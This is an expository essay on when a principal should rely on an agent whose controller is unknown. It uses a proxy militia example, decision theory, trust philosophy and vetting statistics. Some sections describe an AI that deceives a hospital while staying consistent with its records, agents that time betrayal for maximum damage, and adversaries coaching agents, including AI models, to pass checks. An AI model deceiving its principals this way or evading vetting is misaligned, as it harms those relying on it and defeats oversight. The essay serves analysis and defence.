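# Deciding whether to trust an agent when it is uncertain who controls it

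## What does it mean to rely on an agent whose controller is unknown?

Governments, companies and individuals often rely on agents without being able to check fully who those agents are or whom they serve. A police force might pay an informant, a state might arm a militia, or an office might give an AI system access to its files. In each case, the agent's work may end up serving someone else. Economists study much of this as the principal-agent problem, philosophers study it as a question of trust, and scholars of war encounter it in proxy wars.

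Suppose a state has a stake in a civil war across its border but does not want to send its own soldiers. A militia that formed a few months ago contacts the state through a businessman, and its commander offers to hold a border valley in return for rifles, money and intelligence about enemy movements. The state's officials have met the commander twice and know few of his men. They cannot rule out that the enemy government set up the militia or has bought it since.

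This offer is invented, but real governments face similar choices. Groh's *Proxy War* starts with the American debate over Syria, in which Senator John McCain pressed the White House to arm the rebels to bring down the Assad regime without committing regular American forces. In Groh's account, officials turn to a proxy (an armed group that a state supports to fight for the state's ends) when doing nothing seems too weak and sending the army seems excessive.

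The state in the example is the *principal*, the person or body that must decide whether to rely on someone else. The militia is the *agent*, the person, group or machine that acts for the principal. The *controller* is whoever's instructions or interests the agent follows when they conflict with someone else's. The definition specifies conflict because on most days there is none, and the agent can then act the same way whoever controls it. For example, if the enemy is content to leave the valley alone this winter, the militia will hold it whoever it works for.

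A *hidden controller* is a controller other than the principal, unknown to the principal. An allied government with its own plans for the valley would count, so a hidden controller need not be hostile. The dangerous case is a *rival-controlled* agent, which serves an adversary of the principal while appearing to serve the principal.

*Exposure* is the most the principal can lose through the agent, given the access and resources the agent holds. If the state gives the militia two hundred rifles, it could lose the rifles and suffer whatever harm the enemy could do with them. If it also hands over the names of its informants in the valley, its exposure rises steeply, even though the militia hasn't changed. The principal can therefore partly control its exposure even when it knows nothing about the commander's loyalties.

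Groh distinguishes donating assistance, where a state supplies a group without trying to direct it, from proxy war, where the state directs the group's use of force. Only proxy war involves a principal and an agent in Groh's sense. The distinction matters less for the state's exposure, since an enemy can also capture or buy weapons that the state supplied without instructions.

### Identity, composition and control

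The officials are ignorant of several things at once, and it helps to keep them apart because different enquiries settle them.

Ignorance of identity means not knowing whether an actor is who it claims to be. The man at the meeting may be using the name of a commander who died last year. Someone who served with the real commander could quickly tell whether this is him.

Ignorance of composition means not knowing who or what the agent is made of. The commander may be who he says he is, while half his fighters came over last month from a unit that fought for the enemy. The militia has one name and one spokesman, but its members may want different things.

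Not knowing who controls an agent means not knowing whose orders it would follow if they conflicted. Suppose officials relying on a militia have confirmed its commander's name and have an accurate roster of its fighters. They may still not know that the enemy has imprisoned his brother and that he obeys the jailers. Control is harder to establish than a name or a roster because it concerns what the militia would do in circumstances that have not yet come up. But a principal does not always need to know an agent's identity before judging who controls it, since an informant who never gives a name may be entirely loyal.

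Doubt about who controls an agent is separate from doubt about its competence. A loyal militia can still lose the valley because its men shoot badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* distinguishes competence from willingness, and anyone who trusts has to count on both. In most of life more competence is better, but not when the controller is in doubt, because skill makes a loyal militia more useful and a rival-controlled one more destructive. Officials who test only whether the men can fight learn how much is at stake, but they still don't know who will benefit.

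Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, argue that doubts about competence and doubts about willingness also lead to different decisions and call for different precautions. Training is a sensible response if the militia shoots badly, but it is about the worst thing the state could offer if the enemy controls the militia.

### Hidden type and hidden action

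Economists classify a principal's problems with an agent by when they arise. Some exist before the two sides agree on anything, because the agent already has a *type*, a fixed characteristic that the principal cannot see. In the example, the militia's type is loyal, self-interested or rival-controlled.

Hidden types lead to *adverse selection*, in which the terms on offer attract the wrong agents. The standard illustration is George Akerlof's 1970 model of the used-car market. Sellers know whether their cars are bad, but buyers know only the odds, so buyers offer a price that suits an average car. Owners of good cars find the price too low and withdraw. The cars still for sale are worse on average, so buyers lower their offers, and more owners of better cars withdraw.

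A state that cannot tell militias apart is in the buyer's position. It offers every group the same modest terms, which a capable, loyal commander with other backers may reject. A militia controlled by a rival has little reason to refuse, because the rival can make up the difference. The groups that accept are therefore worse, on average, than militias as a whole. This is an inference from the model, not a finding about militias, and its strength depends on how many groups rivals sponsor. Still, it gives officials a reason to closely examine an agent that volunteers and asks for very little.

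Other difficulties arise after the agreement, when the principal cannot see or cannot punish what the agent does. Economists call this *moral hazard*. A driver with full insurance, for example, may take less care of the car. In Groh's example, a landlord gives a tenant a small credit on the lease for shovelling snow. Eventually the tenant would rather do something else one morning, and he gambles that the landlord will not notice or will let it pass. In the militia, a commander might draw pay for three hundred fighters, feed only two hundred, and report patrols that nobody made.

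Economists have good ways to get the tenant to clear the path. The landlord can inspect it, pay for each morning it is cleared, or threaten to end the arrangement. These work because the landlord knows roughly what the tenant wants, which is money and a warm bed. Most principal–agent theory likewise assumes that the agent has its own interests and that the principal knows them. The principal's task is then to write terms under which serving the principal also serves the agent. Furlong, in *The Conceptualization of 'Trust' in Economic Thought*, traces a more suspicious version of the theory to the economist Oliver Williamson, who allowed for agents that conceal and lie, though still for their own gain. Williamson called this "self-interest seeking with guile" and held that not everyone behaves this way, but that it is costly to find out who will.

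Now suppose the tenant is secretly paid by a rival landlord who wants copies of the keys. He shovels every morning because that keeps him in the building. An inspection finds a clean path, and a larger credit on the lease changes nothing because his main reward comes from the rival.

There is a further difference, in how far the harm goes. A self-interested agent harms the principal as a by-product, and stops where there is nothing more in it for the agent. A rival gains from the principal's loss as such, so the only limit on the damage is what the agent is able to do, which is the principal's exposure. Ordinary principal–agent theory is incomplete here. (Models of *common agency*, in which two or more parties try to direct the same agent, are an exception.)

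Official thinking has sometimes overlooked even the ordinary risk that a partner has its own agenda. Groh points out that the Pentagon's Quadrennial Defense Reviews of 2006 and 2010 recommended working through partners but did not warn that partners might use American support in ways that hinder American interests. Groh argues that proxy war can work as long as the policy stays coherent and the intervening state keeps "near-absolute control" over its proxy. A state that does not know whether someone else already controls the proxy would find that condition hard to meet.

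### Trust and trustworthiness

Philosophers mostly use *trust* to mean an attitude. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes trust as an attitude toward people we hope will be trustworthy, and trustworthiness as a property those people have or lack. Economists tend to infer trust from conduct. Furlong reports that for Williamson, and for the sociologist James Coleman, a person shows trust by choosing to risk another's opportunism. The economists' usage suits a decision problem better, so from here on *trust* means the act of relying on an agent, and *trustworthiness* a property of the agent.

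Under these definitions, a state can trust an untrustworthy militia or turn away a trustworthy one. It can also make the right decision and still suffer for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls trust justified when it is rational, for instance because good evidence supports it, and well-grounded when the trusted party is in fact trustworthy. If officials weigh good evidence properly and arm a militia that later proves to be the enemy's, their trust was justified but not well-grounded. At the time of the decision, officials can aim for no more than justified trust.

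Furlong collects further conditions on trust that apply to the militia. Trust is always trust to do something, so the state might reasonably rely on the militia to hold the valley but refuse to trust it with the names of informants. Trust also requires a choice. If the state had no way to decline, its reliance on the militia would not need trust to explain it. And trustworthiness does not guarantee performance. The economist Partha Dasgupta observed that even a trustworthy person will fail you if the incentives to do so are strong enough.

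In 1988, the sociologist Diego Gambetta defined trustworthiness in terms of probability. To call someone trustworthy is to say that they are likely enough to do something helpful to us, or at least not harmful, for us to consider cooperating with them. This probability is subjective, meaning that it measures how confident the truster is given what they know, and it doesn't have to be based on a count of past cases.

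Castelfranchi and Falcone object that treating trust as a subjective probability leaves out most of what matters. They agree with Williamson that if trust is only a subjective probability, the word *trust* is redundant and economists should drop it. But a probability has to be based on something. They imagine an anxious father whose daughter is out with a boy from her brother's school. The father asks his son about the boy's upbringing, character and morals rather than the probability that the boy will assault her, because he could form an expectation only from such things.

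The objection is right about where the probability of failure comes from and how to respond to it. Two militias may seem equally likely to fail, one because its men are untrained and the other because the enemy may control it, and the state should treat them quite differently. But the state still needs probabilities, because it must decide whether to rely on a militia, and that requires weighing the possible outcomes. Castelfranchi and Falcone themselves describe trust as a matter of degree and the decision to rely as yes or no. Gambetta's phrase "high enough" refers to the threshold at which the degree of trust is sufficient for relying on the agent, and that threshold depends on what the principal stands to gain and lose.

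The political theorist Russell Hardin looked at why an agent would behave well. In *Internet Capital*, Hardin (2004) considers two people who regularly do things for each other. If I am quite sure that you value our relationship enough to want it to continue, I can trust you, because you then have your own reason to look after my interests. Hardin calls this trust as encapsulated interest, because your interests encapsulate mine. On this account, you might still let me down, but you have a strong interest in not doing so.

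The account fits a long alliance much better than a first meeting with a commander. Hardin says that nobody can have a vast number of such relationships, and that even good ones do not support trust when the stakes are very large. He asks whom you would trust enough to sell them your house on a legally unenforceable promise of monthly payments for twenty years. When a relationship is too weak to support trust, people rely on third parties, such as a neighbour who vouches for a plumber or a professional body that tests its members. The state might turn to an ally who has worked with the militia before, but this helps only if the ally is reliable.

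The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a deeper objection to Hardin's account of trustworthiness. In its example, an employer treats the women who work for him reasonably well because he wants to keep them around to fantasise about. He serves most of their interests but ignores one that they do not know he is violating. He would be trustworthy on Hardin's account, but the women would surely disagree if they knew his motive.

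A militia controlled by a rival is in much the same position. It badly wants the relationship to continue, because that is how it gets rifles and intelligence, and it will serve the state's interests in every respect the state can see. Hardin could fairly answer that such a militia has not encapsulated the interest that matters. But the officials see only that the commander is keen to keep working with them, as both a loyal commander and an enemy one would be.

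### The militia in numbers

Using the same figures throughout makes arguments about reliance easier to compare. The figures below are invented, and the unit is arbitrary.

| The militia's type | Whose orders win in a conflict | Worth to the state |
|---|---|---|
| Loyal | The state's | +10 |
| Self-interested | The militia's own leaders' | +2 |
| Rival-controlled | The enemy's | −40 |
| No militia | – | 0 |

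Doing without the militia counts as 0 by convention, though the valley may fare badly without it. The other figures measure how much better or worse the state does by accepting the offer. A loyal militia holds the valley and reports honestly. A self-interested militia pads its payroll and avoids hard fighting, but still leaves the state slightly better off. A militia controlled by a rival passes the rifles and intelligence to the enemy and opens the valley when it suits the enemy best.

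That last loss is four times the gain from loyalty. The ratio is a choice, meant for cases where an agent with inside access can do more damage than an honest agent can do good. Under the terms the commander has proposed, the state risks losing 40. A principal who handed over less would risk a smaller loss.

The table also leaves out competence and treats the militia as a single body whose type never changes. Real commanders change sides for money or under threat, and their men do not always follow.

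## When is relying on the agent better than doing without it?

Relying on an agent is a bet on its good conduct, and whether a bet is worth taking depends on the odds and the stakes. Coleman, in *Foundations of social theory* (1990), put trust in these terms. Let p be the probability that the agent behaves well, G the principal's gain if it does, and L the principal's loss if it doesn't. Both G and L are differences from what the principal would have without the agent. Relying brings in G with probability p and costs L with probability 1 − p, while doing without brings in nothing. So relying is the better choice when

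p × G > (1 − p) × L

Solving Coleman's condition for p gives p > L / (G + L), which is a specific threshold for Gambetta's "high enough". If the gain and the loss are equal, the agent only has to be more likely than not to behave well. In the militia example, the state gains 10 from a loyal militia and loses 40 from a rival-controlled one. If those were the only two possibilities, the state would have to be more than 40/50, or 80%, sure of the militia's loyalty.

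The condition can justify relying on an agent that will probably disappoint. A police officer who pays a small sum for a tip might gain 10 if it is good and lose only 1 if it is bad, so the tip is worth buying if the chance that it is good exceeds one in eleven. By the same rule, a principal who is 95% sure of an agent should not rely on it if the possible loss is more than nineteen times the possible gain.

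### Three types instead of two

The militia might also be self-interested, in which case it is worth +2. To include this possibility, the officials multiply each type's worth by its probability and add up the results. Suppose they put the probabilities at 0.7 for loyal, 0.2 for self-interested and 0.1 for rival-controlled:

0.7 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.1 × (−40) = 7 + 0.4 − 4 = +3.4

The state should accept the offer. Now suppose the officials are slightly more suspicious and move a tenth of the probability from loyal to rival-controlled:

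0.6 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.2 × (−40) = 6 + 0.4 − 8 = −1.6

The state should now decline, even though it still has an 80% chance of ending up better off with the militia than without it.

The break-even point lies between these two cases. If the probability that the agent is self-interested stays at 0.2 and the probability of rival control is r, the probability of loyalty is 0.8 − r. The offer is worth 10 × (0.8 − r) + 0.4 − 40r = 8.4 − 50r. This is zero when r is 0.168, so the state can tolerate a probability of rival control of up to 16.8%.

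Ordinary self-interest matters much less than rival control. Moving one percentage point of probability from loyal to self-interested lowers the state's expected payoff by 0.08, while moving it from loyal to rival-controlled lowers it by 0.5, about six times as much. Even if the officials thought the militia had a 50% chance of being self-interested, the break-even probability of rival control would only fall to 12%. Officials who focus mostly on padded payrolls are therefore probably working on the smaller problem.

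The size of the possible loss matters a great deal. If betrayal would mean a loss of 400 instead of 40, perhaps because the militia will learn the names of the state's informants across the whole region, the offer is worth 8.4 − 410r and the break-even probability is about 2%. At a 1% chance of rival control the offer is worth +4.3, and at 3% it is worth −3.9. Officials probably couldn't learn enough from two meetings with a commander to tell 1% from 3%. When an agent could do that much harm, the calculation is mostly useful for working out how sure the principal would need to be, and often the principal can't be that sure.

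These figures have to measure how much each outcome matters to the state, not just the number of rifles lost. If losing the valley would bring down the government, the officials should count that as part of the loss.

### The alternative to relying on the agent

A state can reasonably rely on a more doubtful agent when its alternative is worse. So far we have counted doing without the militia as zero, but suppose that without it the enemy will probably take the valley this winter, a loss of 10 for the state. The value of relying on the militia is still 8.4 − 50r, so the state should accept the offer if that is greater than −10, which holds for any r below 36.8%.

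A good alternative lowers the probability of rival control that the state should tolerate. If the state could send a small unit of its own, worth a reliable +5, it should choose the militia only if the probability of rival control is below 6.8%. The table gives the highest tolerable probability of rival control for each combination, with the self-interested share still at 0.2.

| What the state's best alternative is worth | If betrayal costs 40 | If betrayal costs 400 |
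|---|---|---|
| +5 | 6.8% | 0.8% |
| 0 | 16.8% | 2.0% |
| −10 | 36.8% | 4.5% |

A desperate state has reason to accept more risk, but the right-hand column shows that it can still tolerate only a small chance of betrayal when the agent could do damage far beyond the problem it was hired to solve.

Relying on the agent has to be compared with the best available alternative. If officials rule out both inaction and sending the army from the outset, and don't consider waiting a month or approaching another group, almost any proxy will look acceptable. People who favour arming the militia also have a reason to describe the alternative as hopeless, so their view of it deserves as much scrutiny as their view of the commander. An enemy that controls the militia can also make the alternative worse by stepping up attacks on the valley just before the commander makes his offer.

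The state should also count only the harm that its own help adds, which favours relying on the militia. If the enemy controls the militia, it already has armed men in the valley, and some of the harm will come whether or not the state accepts the offer. If 10 of the 40 would have happened anyway, the loss from relying is 30, and the break-even probability rises from 16.8% to 21%.

### Letting the agent make decisions

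The calculation so far treats the militia's work as a single job that goes well or badly. But the commander will face choices that nobody foresaw, so the state will also be relying on his judgement. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) argue that whether it is rational to delegate such choices depends on how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how closely its values match the principal's, and its *reach*, meaning the options available to it. They have AI systems in mind, but their framework applies to any agent that chooses on a principal's behalf.

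To separate beliefs from values, suppose first that the agent wants exactly what the principal wants. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, worked out how good the agent's judgement would then have to be for the principal to hand over every decision. Their answer is a condition called *total trust*. Take any uncertain quantity X, such as next year's harvest or the payoff from an attack, and any number t. You totally trust an expert if, on learning that the expert's estimate of X is at least t, your own estimate of X would also be at least t. In symbols, with E for your estimate:

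E(X | the expert's estimate of X ≥ t) ≥ t, for every X and every t

Dorst and colleagues proved that you totally trust an expert if and only if, for every possible decision, you expect the expert's choice to be at least as good for you as any option you could pick yourself.

The militia example illustrates one half of the proof. Suppose the condition fails for the payoff from holding a bridge. The commander will estimate this payoff at either 5 or more, or less than 4. If the officials learned that his estimate was 5 or more, they would expect only 3. Now let the commander choose between holding the bridge and withdrawing for a certain payoff of 4. He will hold the bridge whenever his estimate is 5 or more, and in those cases the officials expect 3 instead of 4. Otherwise he withdraws and they get 4. They would do better to order the withdrawal themselves. Whenever total trust fails, there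 is a decision like this one that the principal should not hand over.

In an example from Herrmann and colleagues, the world is in state a or state b, and the principal thinks each equally likely. The agent will assign 80% probability to a if a is true and 90% to b if b is true. A correct bet on the state wins 1 and a wrong one loses 1. The principal expects 0 from betting alone and 1 from letting the agent bet, since the agent will always bet on the true state. Dorst and colleagues describe the reverse case, an "anti-expert" who assigns 80% to whichever possibility is false. Letting the anti-expert bet loses 1 every time.

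An agent controlled by a rival can have the same effect as an anti-expert even if its judgement is good. It may know which bet would win and place the other one. Evidence that an agent is well informed therefore supports handing decisions to it only if its values are close enough to the principal's.

### Why handing over everything is so demanding

Herrmann and colleagues next let the agent's values differ from the principal's. They prove that delegating every decision is rational only if the agent would share every preference between options that the principal would hold after learning exactly what the agent believes and wants, whatever that turned out to be. The proof assumes that the agent knows its own beliefs and values, and that some of the decisions have results that depend on what kind of agent it is. They summarise the requirement as near-perfect alignment, where *alignment* means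 the match between the agent's values and the principal's.

The requirement is so strict because a single conflict with a single possible type is enough to violate it. Suppose the state can have an inspector count the militia's rifles tonight at no cost. The count makes no difference if the militia is loyal, but if the enemy controls it, the count will reveal that rifles are missing, and the commander will refuse it if he can. Since the state can only lose by leaving this decision to him, it should keep the decision for itself if there is any chance of rival control, even one in a thousand. The 16.8% threshold applies to the whole bargain the commander has offered, so a probability below it doesn't justify letting him decide everything.

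Much less is necessary when the agent decides only some things. Dorst and colleagues point out that most real deference is limited in this way. You defer to a weather forecaster about tomorrow's weather, but not about whether to throw out last week's bananas. Herrmann and colleagues give an example in which the principal should delegate even though she would disagree with the agent. She thinks rain is 50% likely and will be offered a bet that costs x if it stays dry and pays 1 − x if it rains, but she doesn't know what x will be. The agent's probability of rain is either 60% or 40%. She thinks he is far too cautious, and that it is certain to rain if his probability is 60% and certain to stay dry if it is 40%.

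If x is below 0.4, the agent accepts the bet whatever he thinks about rain, and she would too. If x is above 0.6, both would reject it. If x is between 0.4 and 0.6, he accepts exactly when it will rain, which she could not do alone. She therefore never loses by delegating and sometimes gains. But if x were 0.9 and she learned that his probability was 60%, she would want to take the bet and he would refuse it.

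In that example, the principal and the agent have different beliefs but the same values. When their values differ, the principal has to work out how much harm the differences are likely to do in the decisions in question. Herrmann and colleagues mention investors who use financial advisers despite fees they would rather not pay, because the adviser's competence is worth more than the fee. A state could similarly let a militia decide how to clear snow from a road that both armies use, since even an enemy-controlled commander would want it open. But the state must be right about what the decision covers. If the commander also decides who may travel on the road, the enemy's interests and the state's will soon diverge.

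The principal can also ask for the agent's opinion and still make the decision. *local trust*, a post on the forum LessWrong that draws on the work of Dorst and colleagues, gives the example of Alice, a good but imperfect forecaster. Your own probability of rain is 40%, but if you learned that Alice's was 75%, yours would become 70%. You would do better by letting Alice bet for you than by betting on your original 40%, and better still by hearing her forecast and then betting on your updated 70%. An official who hears the commander's estimate and then decides has the same advantage, as long as the commander isn't choosing his estimates to mislead.

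### An expert with a bias

Herrmann and colleagues' "noisy expert" example shows how an agent's better information can favor relying on it while its different values count against doing so. Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely, or leave it shut and get 0. If she decides alone, she should open it, because the average amount is 2.

She could instead let Bob decide. Bob first looks into another box and learns one amount that is *not* in Alice's box. But he is biased. He is equally likely to value opening the box at 4 more than it is worth to Alice or at 3 less, and Alice doesn't know which.

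If Bob is biased towards opening, he opens the box whatever he sees, so Alice gets the same 2.00 as before and his information is wasted. If he is biased against opening, he opens the box only when he has seen the −5 elsewhere and so knows that Alice's box is safe. He never loses her money, but he often leaves a 3 or an 8 unopened, and her average payoff is 11/6, or about 1.83. The average over both biases is 23/12, or about 1.92. This is slightly less than 2.00, so Alice should decide for herself.

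Without any bias, Bob would open the box unless he had seen the 8, and Alice would get 14/6, or about 2.33. Bob's information therefore increases her payoff by about 0.33, and his bias reduces it by about 0.42. If Alice thought Bob might be unbiased, and the two biases were otherwise equally likely, delegating would be better once the chance that he was unbiased rose above one in five. An agent who is probably biased can still be worth using when the decision is small and the bias is unrelated to wanting Alice to lose.

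### More options, better and worse

Bob could also be useful because he can do things that Alice can't. In another of Herrmann and colleagues' examples, he shares Alice's beliefs and values, but she can reach only three boxes and he can reach those and two more. Each of them will face one box, picked at random from those they can reach, and will know the possible amounts inside but not which one it holds. Alice's three boxes are worth 2, 0 and −1.67 on average if opened. She leaves the last one shut, so she can expect about 0.67. Bob's extra boxes are worth 2.5 and 5, which raises his average to 1.90. Alice could pay him a fee of up to 1.23 and still gain by delegating.

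Herrmann and colleagues add that an agent with enough reach could be worth using even if it were hostile. If Bob's worst option were better for Alice than her own best option, she should delegate to him even if he were trying to hurt her. A militia that can hold a valley can also surrender it, so it is hard to think of one that would meet this condition.

Giving an agent more options can also make things worse. If we add a sixth box that always holds −40, a Bob who shares Alice's values will leave it shut, but a hostile Bob will open it. Harmful options therefore raise the principal's exposure even if a loyal agent would never use them. A state takes this kind of risk when it gives a militia the names of its informants so that the two can work together.

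### Agents that choose when to betray

Coleman's condition and the calculations of Herrmann and colleagues treat the agent's conduct as something to predict, like the weather. This is reasonable for Bob, whose biases don't depend on what Alice will do. But a hidden controller can choose when the agent betrays the principal, and will probably pick the moment when betrayal does the most damage.

Suppose the militia carries out ten minor patrols honestly and then opens the valley to the enemy on the eleventh occasion. It has behaved well 91% of the time, which is above the 80% that Coleman's condition required. But 91% overstates the probability of good conduct on the eleventh occasion, because that probability fell as the stakes rose. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that a principal who faces many similar decisions could learn by trial and error whether to delegate. In their simulations, a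 standard learning method settled on the better choice, but this worked because each choice had a fixed average payoff. Relying on an agent that is waiting for the right moment to betray the principal has no fixed average payoff to learn. They also warn that trial and error helps less as the stakes rise.

The militia calculation partly avoids this problem by giving probabilities to types instead of to acts. The officials estimate how likely it is that the enemy controls the militia, rather than how often the militia will behave well. They set the loss if the enemy does control it at the state's exposure, which is the most the enemy could inflict. The calculation then doesn't depend on when the betrayal comes.

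Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, go further by letting a hostile agent choose how to mislead. In their model, a hospital uses an AI system to help decide which patients to treat. Treating a patient is worth 1 if the patient needs it and -1 if not, and not treating is worth 0. The AI either is helpful or tries to make the hospital do as badly as possible. A hostile AI is effectively rival-controlled, but it must avoid detection, so it can never contradict the hospital's records.

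In one case, the records show that 40% of patients need treatment but not which ones. The hospital lets the AI see a new attribute that splits the patients into groups of 40% and 60%, and asks how the attribute relates to need. At best, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment and a helpful AI reports this, so the hospital gains 0.4 per patient. But a hostile AI could report that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment and that two thirds of the larger group do. This is consistent with the records, because two thirds of 60% is 40%. The hospital then treats the whole larger group, none of whom need it, and loses 0.6 per patient.

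The hospital could instead use an attribute that singles out just under 20% of patients. No report that fits the records could then lead it to treat more than that share, so it stands to gain or lose about 0.2 per patient. If α is the probability that the AI is hostile, full access is worth 0.4 − α and limited access is worth about 0.2 − 0.4α. Full access is best when α is below one third, limited access is best between one third and one half, and ignoring the AI is best above one half. These figures cover only the best and worst possible cases, not the many in which the attribute is only slightly informative.

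When no more than a third of patients need treatment, the records leave less room for lying. The most the hospital can lose then equals the most it can gain, and Fudenberg and Liang find a single threshold of one half, the same as Coleman's condition gives for equal stakes. The threshold for full access is stricter in the 40% case because a hostile AI has more ways to lie without being caught. So the loss in Coleman's condition should be the worst the agent could do without being caught, which may be much larger than the damage an unlucky or careless agent would cause.

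The more the state entrusts to the militia, the more the enemy could gain by bribing its commander, and the harder the enemy is likely to try. The probability of rival control may therefore rise with the loss. Neither approach captures this, because the calculations above varied one and held the other fixed.

### Where the probabilities could come from

Furlong notes that economists who treat trust as a probability assume that people can assign a probability to any future event. That is a strong assumption when the event depends on an unknown militia. There are a few ways to begin estimating the probability, but none is very reliable.

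The officials could start with past cases. If three of the fifty militias the state has supported turned out to be working for an enemy, the starting figure is 6%. But that counts only the cases that were discovered. If half of such cases stay hidden, the figure should be 12%. The officials might raise it further if the militia volunteered and asked for very little, as Akerlof's analysis of the used-car market suggests.

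They could also estimate the chance of enemy control from what the enemy would have had to do. Perhaps there is a 50% chance that the enemy tried to place or buy a militia in the valley, and one such attempt in four succeeds, which gives 12.5%. This lets officials argue about each part separately, and ask who introduced the commander, what the enemy knows of the valley and whether it has done this elsewhere.

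All these figures are invented, but they show how precisely the officials need to estimate the probability of betrayal. If betrayal would mean a loss of 40, the state could accept the offer, because both 12% and 12.5% are below the 16.8% threshold. If the loss would be 400, it should refuse, because both are far above the 2% threshold. In either case, the officials only need to agree on which side of the threshold the probability falls. But if they can only narrow it to between 5% and 30%, the offer with a loss of 40 could be worth anything from +5.9 to −6.6. They would then need better evidence about the militia, or a way to decide that doesn't depend on a probability.

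## What do vetting and good service reveal about loyalty?

Officials who cannot settle on a probability of rival control can look for evidence that would change it. They might question the commander, ask an ally about him, or watch how his men behave for a few months. Bayes' rule lets them calculate how far each piece of evidence should move the probability. It starts from a *prior*, the probability before the evidence, and gives a *posterior*, the probability after it. For a militia that has passed a check, the rule is

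P(rival-controlled | pass) = P(rival-controlled) × P(pass | rival-controlled) / P(pass)

where the vertical bar means "given".

Take the more suspicious officials from the earlier calculation, who put the probabilities at 0.6 for loyal, 0.2 for self-interested and 0.2 for rival-controlled. Suppose they vet the commander, which means checking him before they rely on him. Their check flags 80% of rival-controlled militias, but it also wrongly flags 10% of the others. Out of 100 militias like this one, the results would be:

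| | Loyal | Self-interested | Rival-controlled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 54 | 18 | 4 | 76 |
| Flagged | 6 | 2 | 16 | 24 |

Four of the 76 militias that pass are rival-controlled, so a pass lowers the probability of rival control from 20% to 5.3%.

The 76 militias that pass are worth a total of 54 × 10 + 18 × 2 − 4 × 40 = 416 to the state. If the state accepts them and turns the rest away, it gains an average of 4.16 for each of the 100 militias checked. Relying on a militia that has passed is worth 5.47 on average, because the 416 is then divided by 76 instead of 100. Without the check, the offer was worth −1.6, so the state would have declined it and got 0. The check is therefore worth 4.16 per militia, and the state should give up no more than that to run it.

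Economists call this the *value of information*. A perfect check would be worth 6.4. This check loses 1.6 of that by letting four enemy militias through and another 0.64 by turning away eight militias that would have done no harm.

Information has no value if it can't change the decision. If the loss from betrayal were 400 instead of 40, relying on a militia that passed the check would be worth about −13.5 on average, so the state should decline even after a pass. Passing a second check of the same quality would lower the probability of rival control to 1.2%, and relying on the militia would then be worth about +3 even at the higher loss. This assumes the two checks are independent, but a cover story that gets an enemy militia past one interviewer will probably work on the next one too.

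### When the enemy prepares for the check

An adversary that learns what a check looks for can prepare its agent to pass, whether the agent is a commander, an employee or an AI model. Suppose the enemy coaches its militias and the check now flags only 30% of them. Of the 86 militias that pass, 14 of them are rival-controlled. The posterior probability of rival control is therefore 16.3%, just under the break-even point, and accepting whatever passes is worth 0.16. The coaching has removed about 96% of the check's value. If detection fell below 28%, the value would be zero, because the state should then decline every militia, whether or not it passed.

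Coaching does more harm if the officials don't know about it. Suppose the check now flags 10% of rival-controlled militias, the same as for everyone else. A pass then gives no information, so the true probability of rival control is still 20%. Officials who believe the old detection rate will think it is 5.3% and accept, and the state will lose 1.44 on average. Without the check, they would have declined and lost nothing.

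The enemy also decides how many false militias to send, so the prior probability that a militia is false depends on the vetting. In *Strategic dynamics of social mimicry* (2013), the political scientist James Fearon models impostors and their targets as reacting to each other. He finds that the amount of mimicry in equilibrium depends on how much the targets care about catching impostors, and that the impostors' own preferences don't determine it.

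The militia figures show how this can happen. Suppose running the original check lowers officials' payoff by 1, so that it is worth running only if more than about 5.5% of militias are rival-controlled. If fewer were, officials would stop checking and the enemy could safely send more. If more were, officials would check every militia, and the enemy would send fewer, provided getting caught hurts the enemy enough. The share would settle around 5.5%. If betrayal lowered officials' payoff by 400, checking would be worthwhile above about 0.6%, and the share would settle there.

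So a larger possible loss needn't mean a higher probability of rival control, though it might if officials ignored the enemy's incentives. The argument works only if the enemy knows roughly how hard officials look and there are enough militias for both sides to adjust. I would give it little weight when judging the first commander who turns up.

### Looking for rare spies

Vetting is hardest when disloyalty is rare. The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) used the example of 10,000 government employees, 10 of whom are spies. A polygraph records heart rate, breathing and similar responses while someone answers questions, and an examiner infers from them whether the person is lying. The examiner can set a low threshold for failing the test, to catch most spies, or a high one, to spare loyal employees.

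| Threshold | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Spies who pass | Loyal employees who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set to catch most spies | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 8,392 |
| Set to limit false alarms | 2 | 39 | 8 | 9,951 |

With the low threshold, about one in 200 of the people who fail is a spy. With the high threshold, it is about one in 20, but eight of the ten spies keep their jobs. The high threshold classifies more than 99.5% of the employees correctly, but passing everybody without a test would classify 99.9% correctly.

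These figures assume the polygraph is more accurate than the research suggests. They use an accuracy index of 0.90, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The National Research Council found a median of 0.86 in 52 sets of laboratory data, and it expected accuracy to be lower in real screening. Most of the research concerned specific incidents, such as a mock theft. An examiner who screens employees has no specific incident to ask about, so the questions must be general, such as whether someone has ever revealed classified information. Honest people may be unsure how to answer those.

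The trouble comes mostly from the base rate, meaning how common spies are. Suppose the same test, at its low threshold, could be used on militias. It would catch 80% of the rival-controlled ones and wrongly fail 16% of the others, so a pass would lower the officials' estimate of the chance that a militia is rival-controlled from 20% to 5.6%. That is nearly as good as the check they started with. The test could therefore be quite helpful to officials who already suspect one militia in five, even though it is close to useless for finding ten spies among ten thousand employees.

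But a militia that works for an enemy has probably had help preparing for a polygraph test. The review warned that countermeasures could seriously undermine polygraph screening, particularly when those who pose major security threats have the incentive and resources to use them well. In laboratories, some deceptive people could appear truthful by using countermeasures, but nobody knew whether they could fool an examiner trained to detect them.

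The National Research Council advised agencies that use the polygraph for screening to treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further. It also thought that testing might deter spies and bring out confessions, because people believe in the machine whether or not it works. The same belief could lead officials to relax other precautions. Stephen Fienberg, the statistician who chaired the review, called the polygraph a "blunt instrument" in the National Academies' *Polygraph Testing Too Flawed for Security Screening* (2002). The Energy Department, which had commissioned the review, later narrowed its screening from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500 in the most sensitive positions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*.

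### Signals that a rival would not copy

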